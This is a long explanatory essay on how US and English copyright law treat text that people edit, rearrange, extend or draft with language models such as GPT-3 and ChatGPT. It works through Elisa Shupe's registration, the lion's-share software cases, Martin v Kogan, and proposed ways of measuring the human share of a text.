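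A dispute over West's headnotes may clarify how much editing copyright requires. HyperLaw did not want to copy the headnotes, so the Second Circuit did not rule on them in 1998. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, revising his 2023 opinion, held that Ross Intelligence, a company that built an AI tool for legal research, had infringed copyright by using 2,243 headnotes from the Westlaw database, according to the ABA Journal. One question on appeal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, is whether a short quotation or paraphrase of a judge's holding can be copyrighted.

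A headnote that quotes a judge is an extreme case of cutting, since the editor keeps a sentence or two of the opinion and drops the rest. If the appeal court accepted that such a headnote is original, people who only trim machine drafts would have a much stronger claim to copyright. The court may not decide this, though. It heard the appeal on 11 June 2026, and Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross's copying was fair use, a defence that can succeed even if the headnotes have copyright.

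Reordering the sentences in the ferry example changes the reader's experience considerably. The second sentence of the draft comes as a shock, whereas a reader of the edited version knows from the start that the islanders are waiting for nothing. Even so, an editor who only swapped these two sentences would almost certainly not gain copyright, because two sentences can only go in two orders. The U.S. Copyright Office generally refuses to register a selection or arrangement of only two or three elements.

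Twelve paragraphs can be arranged in about 479 million orders, but the number matters less than the reason for choosing one. Putting events into chronological order is as routine as alphabetising a telephone directory, but an editor who begins with the ending and works backwards has made a choice that another editor might well not have made. "Substantial rearrangement" was one of the changes that counted in *Weissmann*, but the author had also added and condensed material, so the case does not establish that a new order is enough by itself.

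Editors often cut and reorder at the same time, as Fontanella-Khan did with the drafts of the Guardian column. She had many more options than West's staff, and no convention determined which of GPT-3's arguments were the most thought-provoking. Her selection and arrangement are therefore probably original, even if she wrote none of the column's sentences. A court would want to compare the column with the eight drafts before finding them original.

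When an editor replaces the machine's sentences with new ones, the copyright claim rests on words that a person chose. The editor added the vicar and the bucket to the draft's idea that people were seasick, which anyone may use. The authorities come close to settling this case, because the Copyright Act mentions editorial revisions and the new passage is more than a trivial variation under both *Alfred Bell* and *Batlin*.

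It remains uncertain when a paraphrase becomes a rewrite. "The sea was rough and a lot of people felt sick" has several new words but follows the draft phrase by phrase, so it is closer to substitution. The editor also has to do the rewriting personally. If a second model added the vicar, nobody owns that addition.

**New passages.** An editor who adds a new passage, such as the grandmother in her funeral coat, can claim copyright in it, even if the sentences around it came from a machine. The usual limits still apply, so a new title or a three-word exclamation would not be enough. The U.S. Copyright Office tells applicants who put AI-generated text into a larger text to claim the portions that a person wrote, and it accepted Kashtanova's text on the same basis. It compares such a text to a film with AI-generated special effects, which can have a copyright as a whole even if the effects have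 none.

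## What does the copyright in an edited machine draft cover?

Elisa Shupe wrote a novel with ChatGPT and said that she had changed nearly every sentence it gave her. The Copyright Office registered the book in April 2024, but the registration covers only her selection and arrangement of the sentences, not the sentences themselves. Other people who edit machine drafts can have a much stronger claim, depending on what they contributed and what they ask the Office to register.

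### Elisa Shupe's novel

Shupe published *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel that draws on her own life, on Amazon under the pen name Ellen Rae. *Author granted copyright over book with AI-generated text*, a story that first appeared in WIRED, describes how she registered the novel. On 10 October 2023 she applied for copyright in "the AI-assisted and AI-generated material", asking for an exemption because of her disabilities. The Office refused a week later. Jonathan Askin and Sofia Vescovo of Brooklyn Law School's technology clinic then took up her case and appealed in January 2024.

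They argued that ChatGPT was an assistive technology, comparable to an amputee's prosthetic leg, and that the Office had discriminated against Shupe by refusing her. They also argued that she had compiled the book by selecting and organising pieces of ChatGPT's output. They supplied a long log of her prompts and edits, and a side-by-side comparison of the machine output with the finished novel.

The Office accepted the argument about compiling and did not address the one about disability. It registered her claim to the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". It also backdated the registration to the day she first applied.

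Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the future* describes the decision as extending the Office's treatment of the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn* to text. The Decoder's *US Copyright Office grants partial copyright for book written with ChatGPT's help* describes its general significance as probably limited. Both assessments are fair. The Office had rarely registered an arrangement of machine-written text before, but a registration does not bind any court, and the Office did not publicly explain why it left the sentences out of this one.

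### Why the registration left out her edits

The omission is puzzling because the Office had already accepted in its March 2023 guidance that a person can own original changes to machine text. The most likely reason is that Shupe never claimed her edits separately. She applied to register the whole text, including what ChatGPT had generated. On appeal, her lawyers defended that request with the disability argument and offered the compilation as another basis for registration. The published accounts mention the edits only as evidence of her work. An examiner who accepted only the compilation would have had no separate claim to the revised wording to decide.

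The U.S. Copyright Office's correspondence with Jason Allen suggests that Shupe could have claimed her revisions and excluded ChatGPT's underlying text. The Office says it would have registered Allen's own changes to his Midjourney picture if he had excluded the image Midjourney generated. An applicant can describe the two parts as briefly as "new artwork" and "some preexisting material". Allen's suit over the picture was still before a Colorado court in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

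She would also have had to show that the revisions were original. The side-by-side comparison was the right evidence, but it might not have helped her. Where ChatGPT had written "Mark eyed her, a complex mix of concern and annoyance evident in his gaze", Shupe wrote "Mark studied her, his gaze reflecting both worry and irritation." Her sentence is shorter and less clumsy, but it mostly replaces words with synonyms, which is not usually enough for copyright. Her argument would have been stronger if such changes ran through the whole book and gave it a style that ChatGPT's text lacked. According to the WIRED story, she also changed the structure of some sentences, so this example may not be her best one.

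Shupe's own account of her method did not help either. In the month of her appeal, she joined a brief supporting Stephen Thaler in his case about the Creativity Machine. In *Brief of Legal Professors*, Yanisky-Ravid, Chen and colleagues (2024) told the D.C. Circuit that ChatGPT "can translate Ms. Shupe's concepts into well-crafted language". This wording is close to that of *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, in which the author was whoever "translates an idea" into expression. On that description, ChatGPT did the author's work. The brief was filed in a different case, and there is no sign that Shupe's examiner relied on it. But her appeal had the same weakness. It emphasised how ChatGPT had put her thoughts into words, when her best claim to the wording was what she did to it afterwards.

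The registration is not a ruling that Shupe's edits were unoriginal. If some of them were original, she has had a copyright in them since she saved the file. But a certificate creates a presumption of validity only for the material it covers, so to sue over the edits she would have to prove their originality without that presumption. She would probably also have to register them first.

### New passages, edits and arrangement

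An editor has ordinary copyright in any new passages they write, even if the rest of the text isn't theirs. They can stop someone from copying, translating or closely paraphrasing a single paragraph of their own. Kris Kashtanova has this protection for the words of *Zarya of the Dawn* because the replacement registration, quoted in Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”*, covers the "text" itself. Shupe's registration uses the word "text" only to describe what she arranged.

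Some applicants avoid difficulty by claiming only the part they made without a machine. Tyler Partin, for example, registered the music of a joke song but excluded the lyrics, which he had produced with ChatGPT. He told WIRED that he "didn't do that work."

Original changes to the machine's own sentences have narrower protection. As with a derivative work, it covers only what the editor added. Suppose GPT-3 writes:

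> The council met on Tuesday to discuss the bridge.

An editor changes this to:

> The council met on Tuesday to avoid discussing the bridge, as it had every Tuesday since Easter.

If the editor has made changes like this throughout an article, anyone who reprints the edited article copies the editor's jokes and infringes the copyright. But anyone may report that the council met on Tuesday, even in GPT-3's exact words, and a rival who obtained the unedited draft could publish all of it.

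When edits are scattered through every sentence of a text, it is hard to copy much of it without copying some of them. But scattered edits tend to be small, and a court would have to separate them from the machine's words before deciding whether the copier had taken enough human expression to infringe. An editor who puts the same effort into completely rewriting a few paragraphs will have a claim that is much easier to prove.

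Third, an editor can own the arrangement of the whole, as in an anthology. *Zarya of the Dawn* is only 18 pages long, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023), but the Copyright Office found enough creativity in the choice of pictures and their placement with the text on each page.

A machine-drafted novel has no obvious units to select and arrange, unlike an anthology, where each poem or story is a separate work. If the units were single words, a copyright in their selection and arrangement would cover the entire text, and the Office's refusal to protect the sentences would have no effect. The units in Shupe's case must therefore be larger than words. Hogan Lovells calls the book a compilation of sentences, while the WIRED story refers to snippets of text.

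The scope of the copyright should depend on what the human arranged. ChatGPT's answers already have their sentences in order, so if an editor leaves a five-paragraph answer intact, the order of those paragraphs comes from ChatGPT and belongs to nobody. The editor's arrangement begins where they cut the answer, moved part of it or joined it to another one. Shupe's log of prompts and edits was therefore probably more useful to her than the finished book, because a reader of the book cannot tell which joins were hers.

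### When the human writes first

A person can also write the first draft and ask the model to rework it. The human text is then an expressive input, and its author still owns whatever part of it remains perceptible in the output.

The main example in the U.S. Copyright Office's report is another picture by Kashtanova, *Rose Enigma*. They drew a mask-like face with roses by hand, then gave the drawing to an image generator with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The generator added realistic lips and rosebuds, and new lighting and shadows. In March 2023 the Office registered the picture, but only for "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that a viewer could clearly see and separate from the machine's contribution.

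The Office's Review Board reached the opposite result that December for the picture *Suryast*. The applicant had taken a photograph and used a program to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to it. The Board refused registration because he had too little control over the output. The Office later distinguished the two cases by saying that the photograph, unlike Kashtanova's drawing, was not clearly visible in the result.

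The word "unaltered" would cause trouble if the Office applied it literally to prose. Suppose a writer's first draft contains this sentence:

> I hid the letter in the flour, because nobody in that house had ever baked.

The writer asks GPT-3 to put the story into the third person, and it returns:

> She hid the letter in the flour, because nobody in that house had ever baked.

GPT-3 has altered the sentence, but everything original in it still comes from the writer. The Office uses the same kind of conversion as an example, so it presumably does not require every word to survive. The result would be different if the writer had asked for a formal style and GPT-3 had returned:

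> Concealment presented few difficulties in a household without culinary ambitions.

The writer's idea is still there, but the letter and the flour have gone, and almost none of the writer's expression remains.

The writer keeps the copyright in the original story whatever GPT-3 does to it. A stranger who copies the third-person version therefore copies protected expression from that story, and the writer can rely on the copyright in it. GPT-3's additions stay unprotected, and *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) points out that an applicant must exclude them when registering the reworked text.

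This makes the order of drafting important. Suppose one person writes 1,000 words and has a model replace 200 of them, while another gets 1,000 words from a model and replaces 200. The first may own the expression in 800 words, the second in only 200. If the changes are only synonyms and corrected commas, the first person owns practically the whole text and the second may own none of it.

A writer can also take ideas from a machine draft without using its wording. The U.S. Copyright Office says that someone who consults a model's output but does not incorporate it into their own work has the usual copyright in what they write. So a person who reads GPT-3's outline for an essay, then writes the essay without copying from the outline, has no machine-written material to exclude from a copyright claim.

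### Three people copy a 750-word article

Suppose someone asks GPT-3 for an article about keeping bees in cities, and it returns ten paragraphs of 100 words each. The user deletes four paragraphs and puts the remaining six in a new order. They rewrite two from scratch at the same length and correct only the grammar in the other four. They then write a 150-word opening about being stung at a wedding.

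| Part of the finished article | Words | Who wrote the words | Copyright in the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opening | 150 | The user | Yes |
| Two rewritten paragraphs | 200 | The user | Yes |
| Four paragraphs with corrected grammar | 400 | GPT-3 | No |
| **Total** | **750** | **350 by the user, 400 by GPT-3** | |

The user may also own the copyright in the selection and arrangement, if these are original. Having many options is not enough, even though there are 210 ways to choose six paragraphs from ten and 720 ways to order them. Other editors might well have dropped the four dullest paragraphs and put the rest in the order of the beekeeping year. The user would have a much stronger claim if they had organised the article as a quarrel between a beekeeper and a neighbour.

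A website that copies the whole article infringes because it has taken the user's opening and two rewritten paragraphs. The user can win on those 350 words even if a court finds nothing original in the arrangement. The website cannot defend itself by pointing out that most of the article came from GPT-3. It could, however, delete the user's words and reprint the other 400.

In that case the user would have to rely on the arrangement. The website would still have copied the user's choice of four machine paragraphs and their relative order. Four is more than the two or three elements the Office generally considers too few, but the claim would be weak, and the website could probably defeat it by reordering the paragraphs.

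A blogger who copies one paragraph that GPT-3 wrote takes nothing the user owns. Asking for the paragraph, choosing it over others, correcting its grammar and publishing it first do not give the user copyright in its wording. The user has no copyright in the order of its sentences either, because GPT-3 generated them in that order. The *Urantia* judges similarly protected the arrangement of a whole book but not an individual revelation within it. The blogger could even sell the paragraph, unless it reproduced a passage from another writer's work.

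A newsletter that copies one of the rewritten paragraphs infringes copyright unless it has a defence such as fair use, which might protect a short quotation in a review. It does not matter that the paragraph makes up less than a seventh of the article, or that GPT-3 first suggested its subject. The newsletter may still make the same points about bees in its own words.

This result holds only if the user really rewrote the paragraph. If the draft said "bees can travel several miles in search of food" and the user wrote "bees may fly several miles to find food", the newsletter could argue that the sentence was still GPT-3's with a few synonyms swapped in, and that it only stated a fact anyway. A court would compare the paragraph with the draft, and might find that the user owned only the few sentences that differed substantially.

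The rewriting also makes a large difference to what the user can enforce. If they had just selected and reordered the six paragraphs and corrected their grammar, the only protectable choices in the 600-word article would be in its arrangement. Shupe's registration gave her roughly this protection for a much longer work.

| What someone copies | The article as described above | The 600-word version |
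|---|---|---|
| Everything, in the same order | Infringes | Infringes only if the arrangement is original |
| Everything, with the paragraphs shuffled | Infringes | Probably lawful |
| One paragraph with only its grammar corrected | Lawful | Lawful |
| One of the two rewritten paragraphs | Infringes, unless a defence applies | Does not arise |

### Enforcing a thin copyright

The law professor Matthew Sag called Shupe's protection a "thin copyright", like an editor's in an anthology of other people's poems. Erica Van Loon, a lawyer at Nixon Peabody, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine anything narrower. In theory, a stranger could rearrange the novel's paragraphs and publish them as a different book.

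In practice this threatens a novel much less than an anthology. A rival can shuffle an anthology's poems and still have a book people want to read, but a novel with its paragraphs shuffled is usually worthless, so anyone who wants to profit from the story has to keep most of the order. Thin copyright protects a travel guide or a recipe collection much less than a novel, because its parts make sense separately.

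It also works reasonably well against the simplest kind of piracy, in which someone uploads a copy of the whole book and sells it. Shupe's lawyers had wanted to prevent this. Vescovo said they were "extremely satisfied", and Askin's team hoped other people who write with AI could do the same. Shupe called the result a win for now but "in some ways" a compromise, and she still thought she should own the text itself.

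Paraphrase is a more serious problem. A rival can give a current model the whole novel and ask it to reword every sentence while keeping the events in order. If Shupe had written the sentences, she could argue that this was an unauthorised adaptation of her text. With a copyright only in the arrangement of ChatGPT's text, she would have to argue that the rival had copied her arrangement even though none of the original sentences remained. She might have a better claim if she had devised a detailed plot herself, but that claim would be based on her own contribution to the story rather than on the arrangement.

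Copiers may be more cautious than the law requires, because they usually cannot tell which sentences they are free to copy. In the bee article, for example, nothing on the page distinguishes GPT-3's paragraphs from the user's. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that a limited registration gives the public notice of what the owner cannot claim. This works quite well for Shupe's book, because the registration covers none of its sentences. For a mixed text, the registration may give little more than notice that some of the wording came from a machine, without identifying which parts.

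### What the owner can license

A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so an editor has less to license when copyright covers less of the text. The owner of the bee article can license the whole article to a magazine, because anyone who reprints all of it needs permission for the 350 human words. But the owner cannot give the magazine exclusive rights in the four paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote, so neither of them can use copyright law to stop a competitor from printing those paragraphs.

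The same limit affects extracts. A publisher that buys a novel may hope to sell a chapter to a newspaper before publication. If ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the chapter and the author didn't rearrange it, the newspaper would be paying for early access and the author's cooperation, but could not get an enforceable exclusive right to the words. Film rights are also uncertain, because a producer mainly wants the characters and plot, and a copyright limited to the arrangement of sentences is a poor basis for selling them.

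Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, says authors can copyright AI-generated material "to some extent", and gives Shupe as her example. The extent matters in contract negotiations, because an author who promises exclusive rights in every sentence promises more than they own if a model wrote some of them. The contract could instead identify the human-written passages and the arrangement, and state that anyone may use the rest.

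An editor who expects to license a text can also choose which parts to put in their own words. In the bee article, the user wrote the opening, a wedding story that another publication might well want to quote, and left GPT-3's wording in four paragraphs that may contain only general information about hives. If the user had instead rewritten 350 words of the general information and let GPT-3 write the opening, they would own just as many words, but a rival could reprint the wedding story without paying.

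## Does the human share of the work decide authorship, and can it be measured?

People who publish text written with a language model often give the human or machine share as a percentage. The best-known figures are for two novels, *Death of an Author* and *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, and neither came from a careful count. Even an exact figure would not settle who owns a text, because ownership under American law depends on which expression is human, and a percentage doesn't identify that expression.

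### Two novelists and their numbers

*Death of an Author* is a murder mystery that Stephen Marche, a novelist and journalist, published in May 2023 under the name Aidan Marchine. He used ChatGPT, Sudowrite and Cohere to produce the text, and says that 95 per cent of the language is machine-generated, according to a review reprinted in The New Zealand Herald. The publisher's announcement, Pushkin Industries' *Death of an Author* (2023), gives the same figure and credits Marche with the other 5 per cent.

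In his essay *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip Hop* (2023), Marche says the commission was for an excellent novel of about 25,000 words, 95 per cent of it computer-generated. The 95 per cent figure therefore began as a target set before the book was written, which is weaker evidence of who wrote what than a count of the finished text would be.

It is also unclear what the remaining 5 per cent refers to. Pushkin says that Marche "skillfully crafted the story outline and machine prompts", but an outline and prompts are not normally part of the finished book. *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, a review from WIRED, quotes Marche giving a third figure, "I am the creator of this work, 100 percent", and then saying that he didn't create the words. The second remark matters more for copyright in the wording. His best claim is probably to the plot, which he worked out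 while skating with his daughter and walking with his son. The plot could be protected if it was detailed enough.

Rie Qudan (also spelled Kudan) gave a much lower figure for machine text. In January 2024 she won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's most important award for early-career writers, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. According to The Japan Times (2024), she said in her acceptance speech that "probably about 5%" of the text came directly from generative AI. *Qudan Rie* (2025), an interview on Nippon.com, reports that she made the number up on the spot. The Guardian's *Author Rie Qudan* (2025) reports that she now calls it only an approximation. The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Author Who Won Award Using 2% ChatGPT*, citing the broadcaster NHK, puts the share below 2 per cent but does not explain who measured it.

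Under the American rule, the correction would hardly matter. The machine text is in a chatbot's replies to the heroine, which Qudan took directly from ChatGPT, according to The Japan Times (2025). A court could examine those lines directly, whether they made up 2 or 5 per cent of the novel. Qudan also told NHK that the novel "really started with chatGPT". A word count would not measure that influence, and it has no bearing on copyright because the concept of a novel is an idea.

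After more than a year of questions about the 5 per cent, an editor at an advertising magazine asked Qudan for a story with the proportions reversed. She wrote "Shadow Rain", supposedly 95 per cent AI and 5 per cent human. According to the Asia Business Daily, she left the theme and the development of the story to ChatGPT, then gave feedback and steered the narrative. The story appeared online with her prompts and the long dialogue that produced it, a record far more useful than the percentage for identifying which words are hers.

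### Could a large share bring ownership of the whole?

Someone who wrote 95 per cent of a novel might reasonably expect to own all of it, because nobody else has a claim to the machine's lines and readers take the book as one work. A simple rule, such as giving the whole to whoever wrote more than half, would also spare courts from sorting through sentences. Joint authorship looks like a precedent, since a co-author who wrote a fifth of a book may still have a share in every page.

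Under section 103(b) of the US Copyright Act, by contrast, authors own only what they contributed, even if they contributed nearly everything. A biographer who writes 400 pages around 20 pages of a Victorian diary has written about 95 per cent of the book, but anyone may still reprint the diary. Nor can a person who edits GPT-3's text claim the whole of it through joint authorship, because a model cannot be a joint author.

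A majority rule would also deny copyright to a person who wrote a brilliant 40 per cent of a text, and it would encourage someone who wrote 49 per cent to add padding. The existing rule is less tidy, but it gives both of them copyright in what they wrote.

The same percentage can also give a writer very different rights. Suppose a person wrote 5 per cent of a 25,000-word novella, or 1,250 words. If those words form a complete scene, the writer can stop anyone from copying it. If the person instead replaced single words, one in every twenty, they may not be able to claim the expression of any one sentence, and their claim would depend on the combined effect of the substitutions.

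Proportion becomes relevant after someone has copied a work. When courts compare computer programs, for instance, they filter out whatever copyright does not protect, then consider how important the copied part is to the owner's program as a whole. They look at what the copier took, not at how much of the work the owner wrote.

### The lion's share test

Some American judges have asked whether a computer program or its user did most of the work. The question came up in a lawsuit over *The Bible Code*, Michael Drosnin's 1997 bestseller about predictions supposedly hidden in the Hebrew Bible. Drosnin used a Torah Soft program that searches for words spelled out by evenly spaced letters and lays out the text in a grid, where one find can cross another as in a crossword. For example, the name "Yitzhak Rabin" appears with 4,772 letters between each letter and the next, and a phrase about an assassin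 crosses it.

Drosnin printed about 100 of these grids in his book without permission, and Torah Soft sued. He and his publishers argued that he was the author of the grids because he had typed in the search terms. Judge Scheindlin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York disagreed in *Torah Soft Ltd. v. Drosnin* (2001). She wrote that a user of the program types a word or phrase and "the Software does the lion's share of the work". She contrasted this with computer art programs, whose users often supply most of the creativity. She also said that Drosnin's search terms were too short to be original.

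Torah Soft still lost. The grids could be protected only if they contained something protectable from the program or its database, and Scheindlin found nothing. The database was the Hebrew Bible with changes by Yochanan Spielberg, a rabbi. He had replaced a letter in each of God's names with a symbol such as an asterisk, because Jewish law forbids forming those names in a medium that people expect to delete. He had also replaced the special forms that five Hebrew letters take at the end of a word. These changes ran throughout the text, so a count of altered characters would have been high, but Scheindlin found the changes functional or routine and gave Spielberg no credit for them.

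The program did most of the work, and neither its user nor its owner could stop anyone from copying the grids. Unedited GPT-3 text is in a similar position in the United States, though Scheindlin ruled as she did because the grids lacked protectable expression, not because a machine had made them.

Later courts turned her remark into a test for the owners of software. The Ninth Circuit's *Design Data Corporation v. Unigate Enterprise, Inc* (2017) concerned a program that produces drawings of steel components from data a user enters. Its owner claimed copyright in drawings a Chinese contractor had made with an unauthorised copy of the program. The judges noted that the copyright in a program may extend to its output if the program does the lion's share of the work and the user's role is so "marginal" that the output reflects the program's contents. They assumed this was the law "without deciding"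 it, because the owner had no evidence that its program met the test.

The visual effects company Rearden owns MOVA Contour, a program that records an actor's facial movements frame by frame so that a studio can transfer them to a digital character. In *Rearden LLC v. Walt Disney Co* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Rearden alleged that another company had used the program without Rearden's permission for films including *Beauty and the Beast* and *Deadpool*. It argued that MOVA performed substantially all the operations that created the output. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the copyright claims because human beings do the lion's share of the creative work, Courthouse News reported, though he left Rearden free to try again.

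Rearden tried again over the villain Thanos in the *Avengers* films, but its own complaint undermined its case. The complaint said that directors perform "the lion's share of the creativity" in facial motion capture and that authorship of the results therefore belongs to them. Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden LLC v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2023) explains that the court accepted this and held that the output files were not protected expression. Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025) reports that a later ruling in the dispute dismissed Rearden's claim for contributory infringement with no chance to refile.

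Tigar's ruling on Thanos came on 21 February 2023, the same day as the Copyright Office's decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Thanos Prevails for Now in VFX Lawsuit Against Disney* notes. The two decisions are largely consistent. An actor's face and a director's instructions determine what MOVA records, so the program's owner did not get ownership of the output. A Midjourney prompt determines much less of the picture, so the Office did not treat Kashtanova as the author of the images.

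The cases do not support the argument that an editor who does the lion's share of the work on a GPT-3 draft owns the whole text. They ask whether the copyright in a *program* extends to its output, so a program owner who fails the test loses a claim, but the user does not gain one. The judges in *Design Data* never said who owned the steel drawings. The test also covers only the extremes, such as a program that does the lion's share or a user whose role is "marginal". No judge said what happens if the work is split evenly, and none of them measured the shares.

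The test doesn't obviously help OpenAI either. A user who types one line and receives a whole article has done very little of the work, but the test also requires the output to reflect the program's contents. Torah Soft's program gave the same grid whenever a user entered the same phrase, and Scheindlin relied on this when she treated the grids as already fixed in the software. GPT-3 at a high temperature may write a new article each time, and the article normally contains none of OpenAI's code.

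### Twenty per cent of a screenplay

English courts sometimes quantify authorship. The television writer Nicholas Martin wrote the screenplay for *Florence Foster Jenkins* (2016), a film about a rich American who sings opera badly. He lived with Julia Kogan, an opera singer, during the early drafts, and after they separated she claimed to be a joint author.

Martin told the court that he had written every word, and that Kogan had supplied encouragement, criticism, spelling corrections and facts about the musical world. Kogan said that their ideas had come so quickly that it was "impossible to know who came up with what". In 2017 the first judge declared Martin the sole author. The judge thought Kogan's contributions "never rose above the level of providing useful jargon", helpful criticism and minor plot suggestions.

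In *Martin v Kogan* (2019), the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial and said that it is never enough to ask who did the writing, because one person can devise a plot while another finds the words. In the judges' view, copyright also protects the effort of "creating, selecting or gathering together" the detailed concepts and emotions that the words express. They approved an earlier case in which a director had given an architect such detailed instructions for a house design that the two were joint authors of the drawings. But a contribution has to be of the kind an author makes. In another case, someone who had specified a piece of software and worked extensively on its bugs was not a joint author with the programmer.

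Mr Justice Meade heard the case again in the High Court of Justice's *Nicholas Martin v Julia Kogan* (2021) and found that Kogan was a joint author with a 20 per cent share. She had contributed to the characters, the music, the choice of historical incidents and the musical terms. Wolters Kluwer's *Martin v Kogan 2* sets out how he reached the figure. He treated the early work, up to the final story outline, as a third of the whole, and gave Kogan a third of that. He treated the writing of the screenplay as the other two thirds, and gave her a tenth of that:

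(⅓ × ⅓) + (⅔ × ⅒) = 11.1% + 6.7% = 17.8%

That is not quite 20 per cent. Either Meade rounded up or the summary simplifies his fractions. Rounding would fit his view that the exercise was "highly subjective" and suited only to a "broad-brush" approach. The two trials also show how much judges can differ, since one gave Kogan nothing and the other gave her a fifth.

Meade first decided that Kogan was an author, by asking whether she had made free and expressive choices in a genuine collaboration, and only then worked out her share, so the 20 per cent is not a threshold that an editor must reach. The Court of Appeal gave two examples in which the size of the contribution was a poor guide to authorship. A session musician who added a four-bar riff to a pop song became its joint author. Ezra Pound cut and revised T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* very extensively, but he acted as a friend and critic,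 and nobody has treated him as its joint author.

The share also requires a human co-author. If Martin had written the screenplay with GPT-3 instead of Kogan, he would have had no co-owner to pay.

An editor of a machine draft is closer to another writer described in the judgment, one who improves someone else's finished work. The Court of Appeal said that such a writer may have a copyright in the result, but that its originality can lie only in what the writer added. So although English law is willing to divide a joint work into shares, it treats this kind of editing much as section 103(b) does.

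One of Meade's findings is unfavourable to people who mainly accept or reject a model's output. Martin had the final say over the screenplay, and the Court of Appeal had said that this deserved credit because choosing is extra work. Meade gave it little weight, reasoning that when someone else makes a suggestion, the only creative decision left is whether to include it.

### Counting words in a writing log

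Words are much easier to count when software has recorded where they came from. Mina Lee, Percy Liang and Qian Yang built such a record in *CoAuthor* (2022), a dataset of 63 people writing with four instances of GPT-3 in 1,445 sessions. According to *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), which reused the data, the writers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and first had to qualify by writing a short, interesting story with a clear ending. They worked from 20 prompts and produced 830 stories and 615 argumentative essays.

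A writer could ask GPT-3 at any point to suggest a continuation of the text, and then accept, reject or revise the suggestion. The software logged each step, when it happened and whether it came from the writer or the model.

According to the summary of results in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024), writers asked for suggestions 11.8 times per text on average and accepted 72.3 per cent of them, yet wrote 72.6 per cent of the words themselves. GPT-3 was therefore very influential if judged by how often writers accepted its suggestions, but much less so if judged by its share of the words.

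These numbers come from one tool in the early 2020s. The writer had to keep writing, and GPT-3 only continued the text when asked. Someone who asks a current model for a complete essay and then corrects it would have a far lower human share, however carefully they worked. The log also records who entered a word but not who thought of it, and better software would not change that. A writer who rejects a suggestion and then types nearly the same sentence gets credit for all of it.

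For copyright, the individual entries in such a log are more useful than the percentage calculated from them. An editor could use the entries to show that they wrote a particular sentence. A reader cannot tell from the figure of 72.6 per cent whether the human words were inventive or merely joined GPT-3's sentences together.

### Feeling like the author

People's own sense of authorship is an even less reliable guide. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), by Fiona Draxler and colleagues, reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, of people using GPT-3 to produce personalised text. Participants did not consider themselves owners or authors of the AI's text, but they also refrained from publicly declaring that an AI had written it. This held whether or not the text was tailored to the participant. Having more influence over the text increased participants' feeling of ownership.

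That last result resembles the legal rule, because a person who changes more of a draft usually has a better claim to part of it. But influence can make someone feel like an owner without giving them any copyright, as when a user rejects nine versions of a paragraph and keeps the tenth.

Participants were also more willing to credit a ghostwriter with ownership if they believed the ghostwriter was human. Their reluctance to name the AI may therefore reflect how people regard machines more than who did the work. Either way, the study is a reason to be careful with bylines and with percentages that writers give from memory. Signing a text that someone else drafted is an old custom, and many participants seem to have extended it to software, so most were not lying about authorship in any ordinary sense.

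English law ignores such feelings when it decides who is a joint author. The Court of Appeal held that Martin and Kogan could be joint authors without having thought of themselves that way, and Meade thought they probably would not have agreed at the time that they were.

### A formula for the human contribution

Yueqi Xie and colleagues proposed a more sophisticated measure in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024). They use information theory, in which a text carries more information the harder it is to predict. Let x be what the human put in, such as a prompt or an outline, and let y be the finished text. The human contribution is then

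I(x; y) / I(y)

The bottom half, I(y), is the information in the finished text. The top half, I(x; y), is the part of that information which the human input already supplied. For a single text, the two can be written as

I(y) = −log₂ p(y)

I(x; y) = log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that a model would produce exactly this text without the human input, and p(y | x) is the probability with that input. Suppose, to use invented numbers, a paragraph has a probability of one in 2²⁰⁰ without the prompt, so it carries 200 bits of information. If the prompt raises the probability to one in 2¹⁵⁰, it has supplied 50 of those bits, and the human contribution is 25 per cent. The score is zero if the prompt doesn't help predict the text, and close to 100 per cent if the user dictates the whole paragraph and the model repeats it.

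Xie and colleagues found that the measure could distinguish degrees of human contribution in several kinds of creative work. It has a clear advantage over counting words because it gives some credit for a prompt or outline that shapes the text without appearing in it. Unlike the Copyright Office's statement about "prompts alone", it also treats prompting as a matter of degree.

But information is different from originality. Suppose a user supplies twelve customers' telephone numbers and asks for a letter that lists them. A random ten-digit number carries about 33 bits, so the twelve carry about 400, which could easily be most of the information in a short letter. The formula would give the user a high score for supplying the kind of facts that Feist was free to copy from Rural's directory.

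The formula also mixes ideas with expression. A request for an article about lighthouses makes the word "lighthouse" much more probable in the result, and the user gets credit for this even though the subject is only an idea. The user's percentage also depends on which model calculates the probabilities. A stronger model may predict the same paragraph more accurately, both with the prompt and without it, so the percentage could change years later even though nobody has edited the text.

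### Different measures, different answers

Suppose GPT-3 writes 100 words in ten sentences, and an editor changes one word in each sentence. The result is 90 per cent GPT-3's if measured by words, but 0 per cent if measured by unchanged sentences. If the editor had made all ten changes in one sentence, both measures would give 90 per cent.

Suppose a person writes a 300-word outline, GPT-3 turns it into 100 words of prose, and the person accepts the prose unchanged. The result is 0 per cent human if we count only the words in the finished text, but 75 per cent human if we count all 400 words written, including the outline. Xie's formula could give almost any percentage, depending on how predictable the prose was from the outline.

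A third person gets 1,000 words from GPT-3 and cuts whole sentences until 100 words are left. This person wrote none of the text but chose which sentences to keep.

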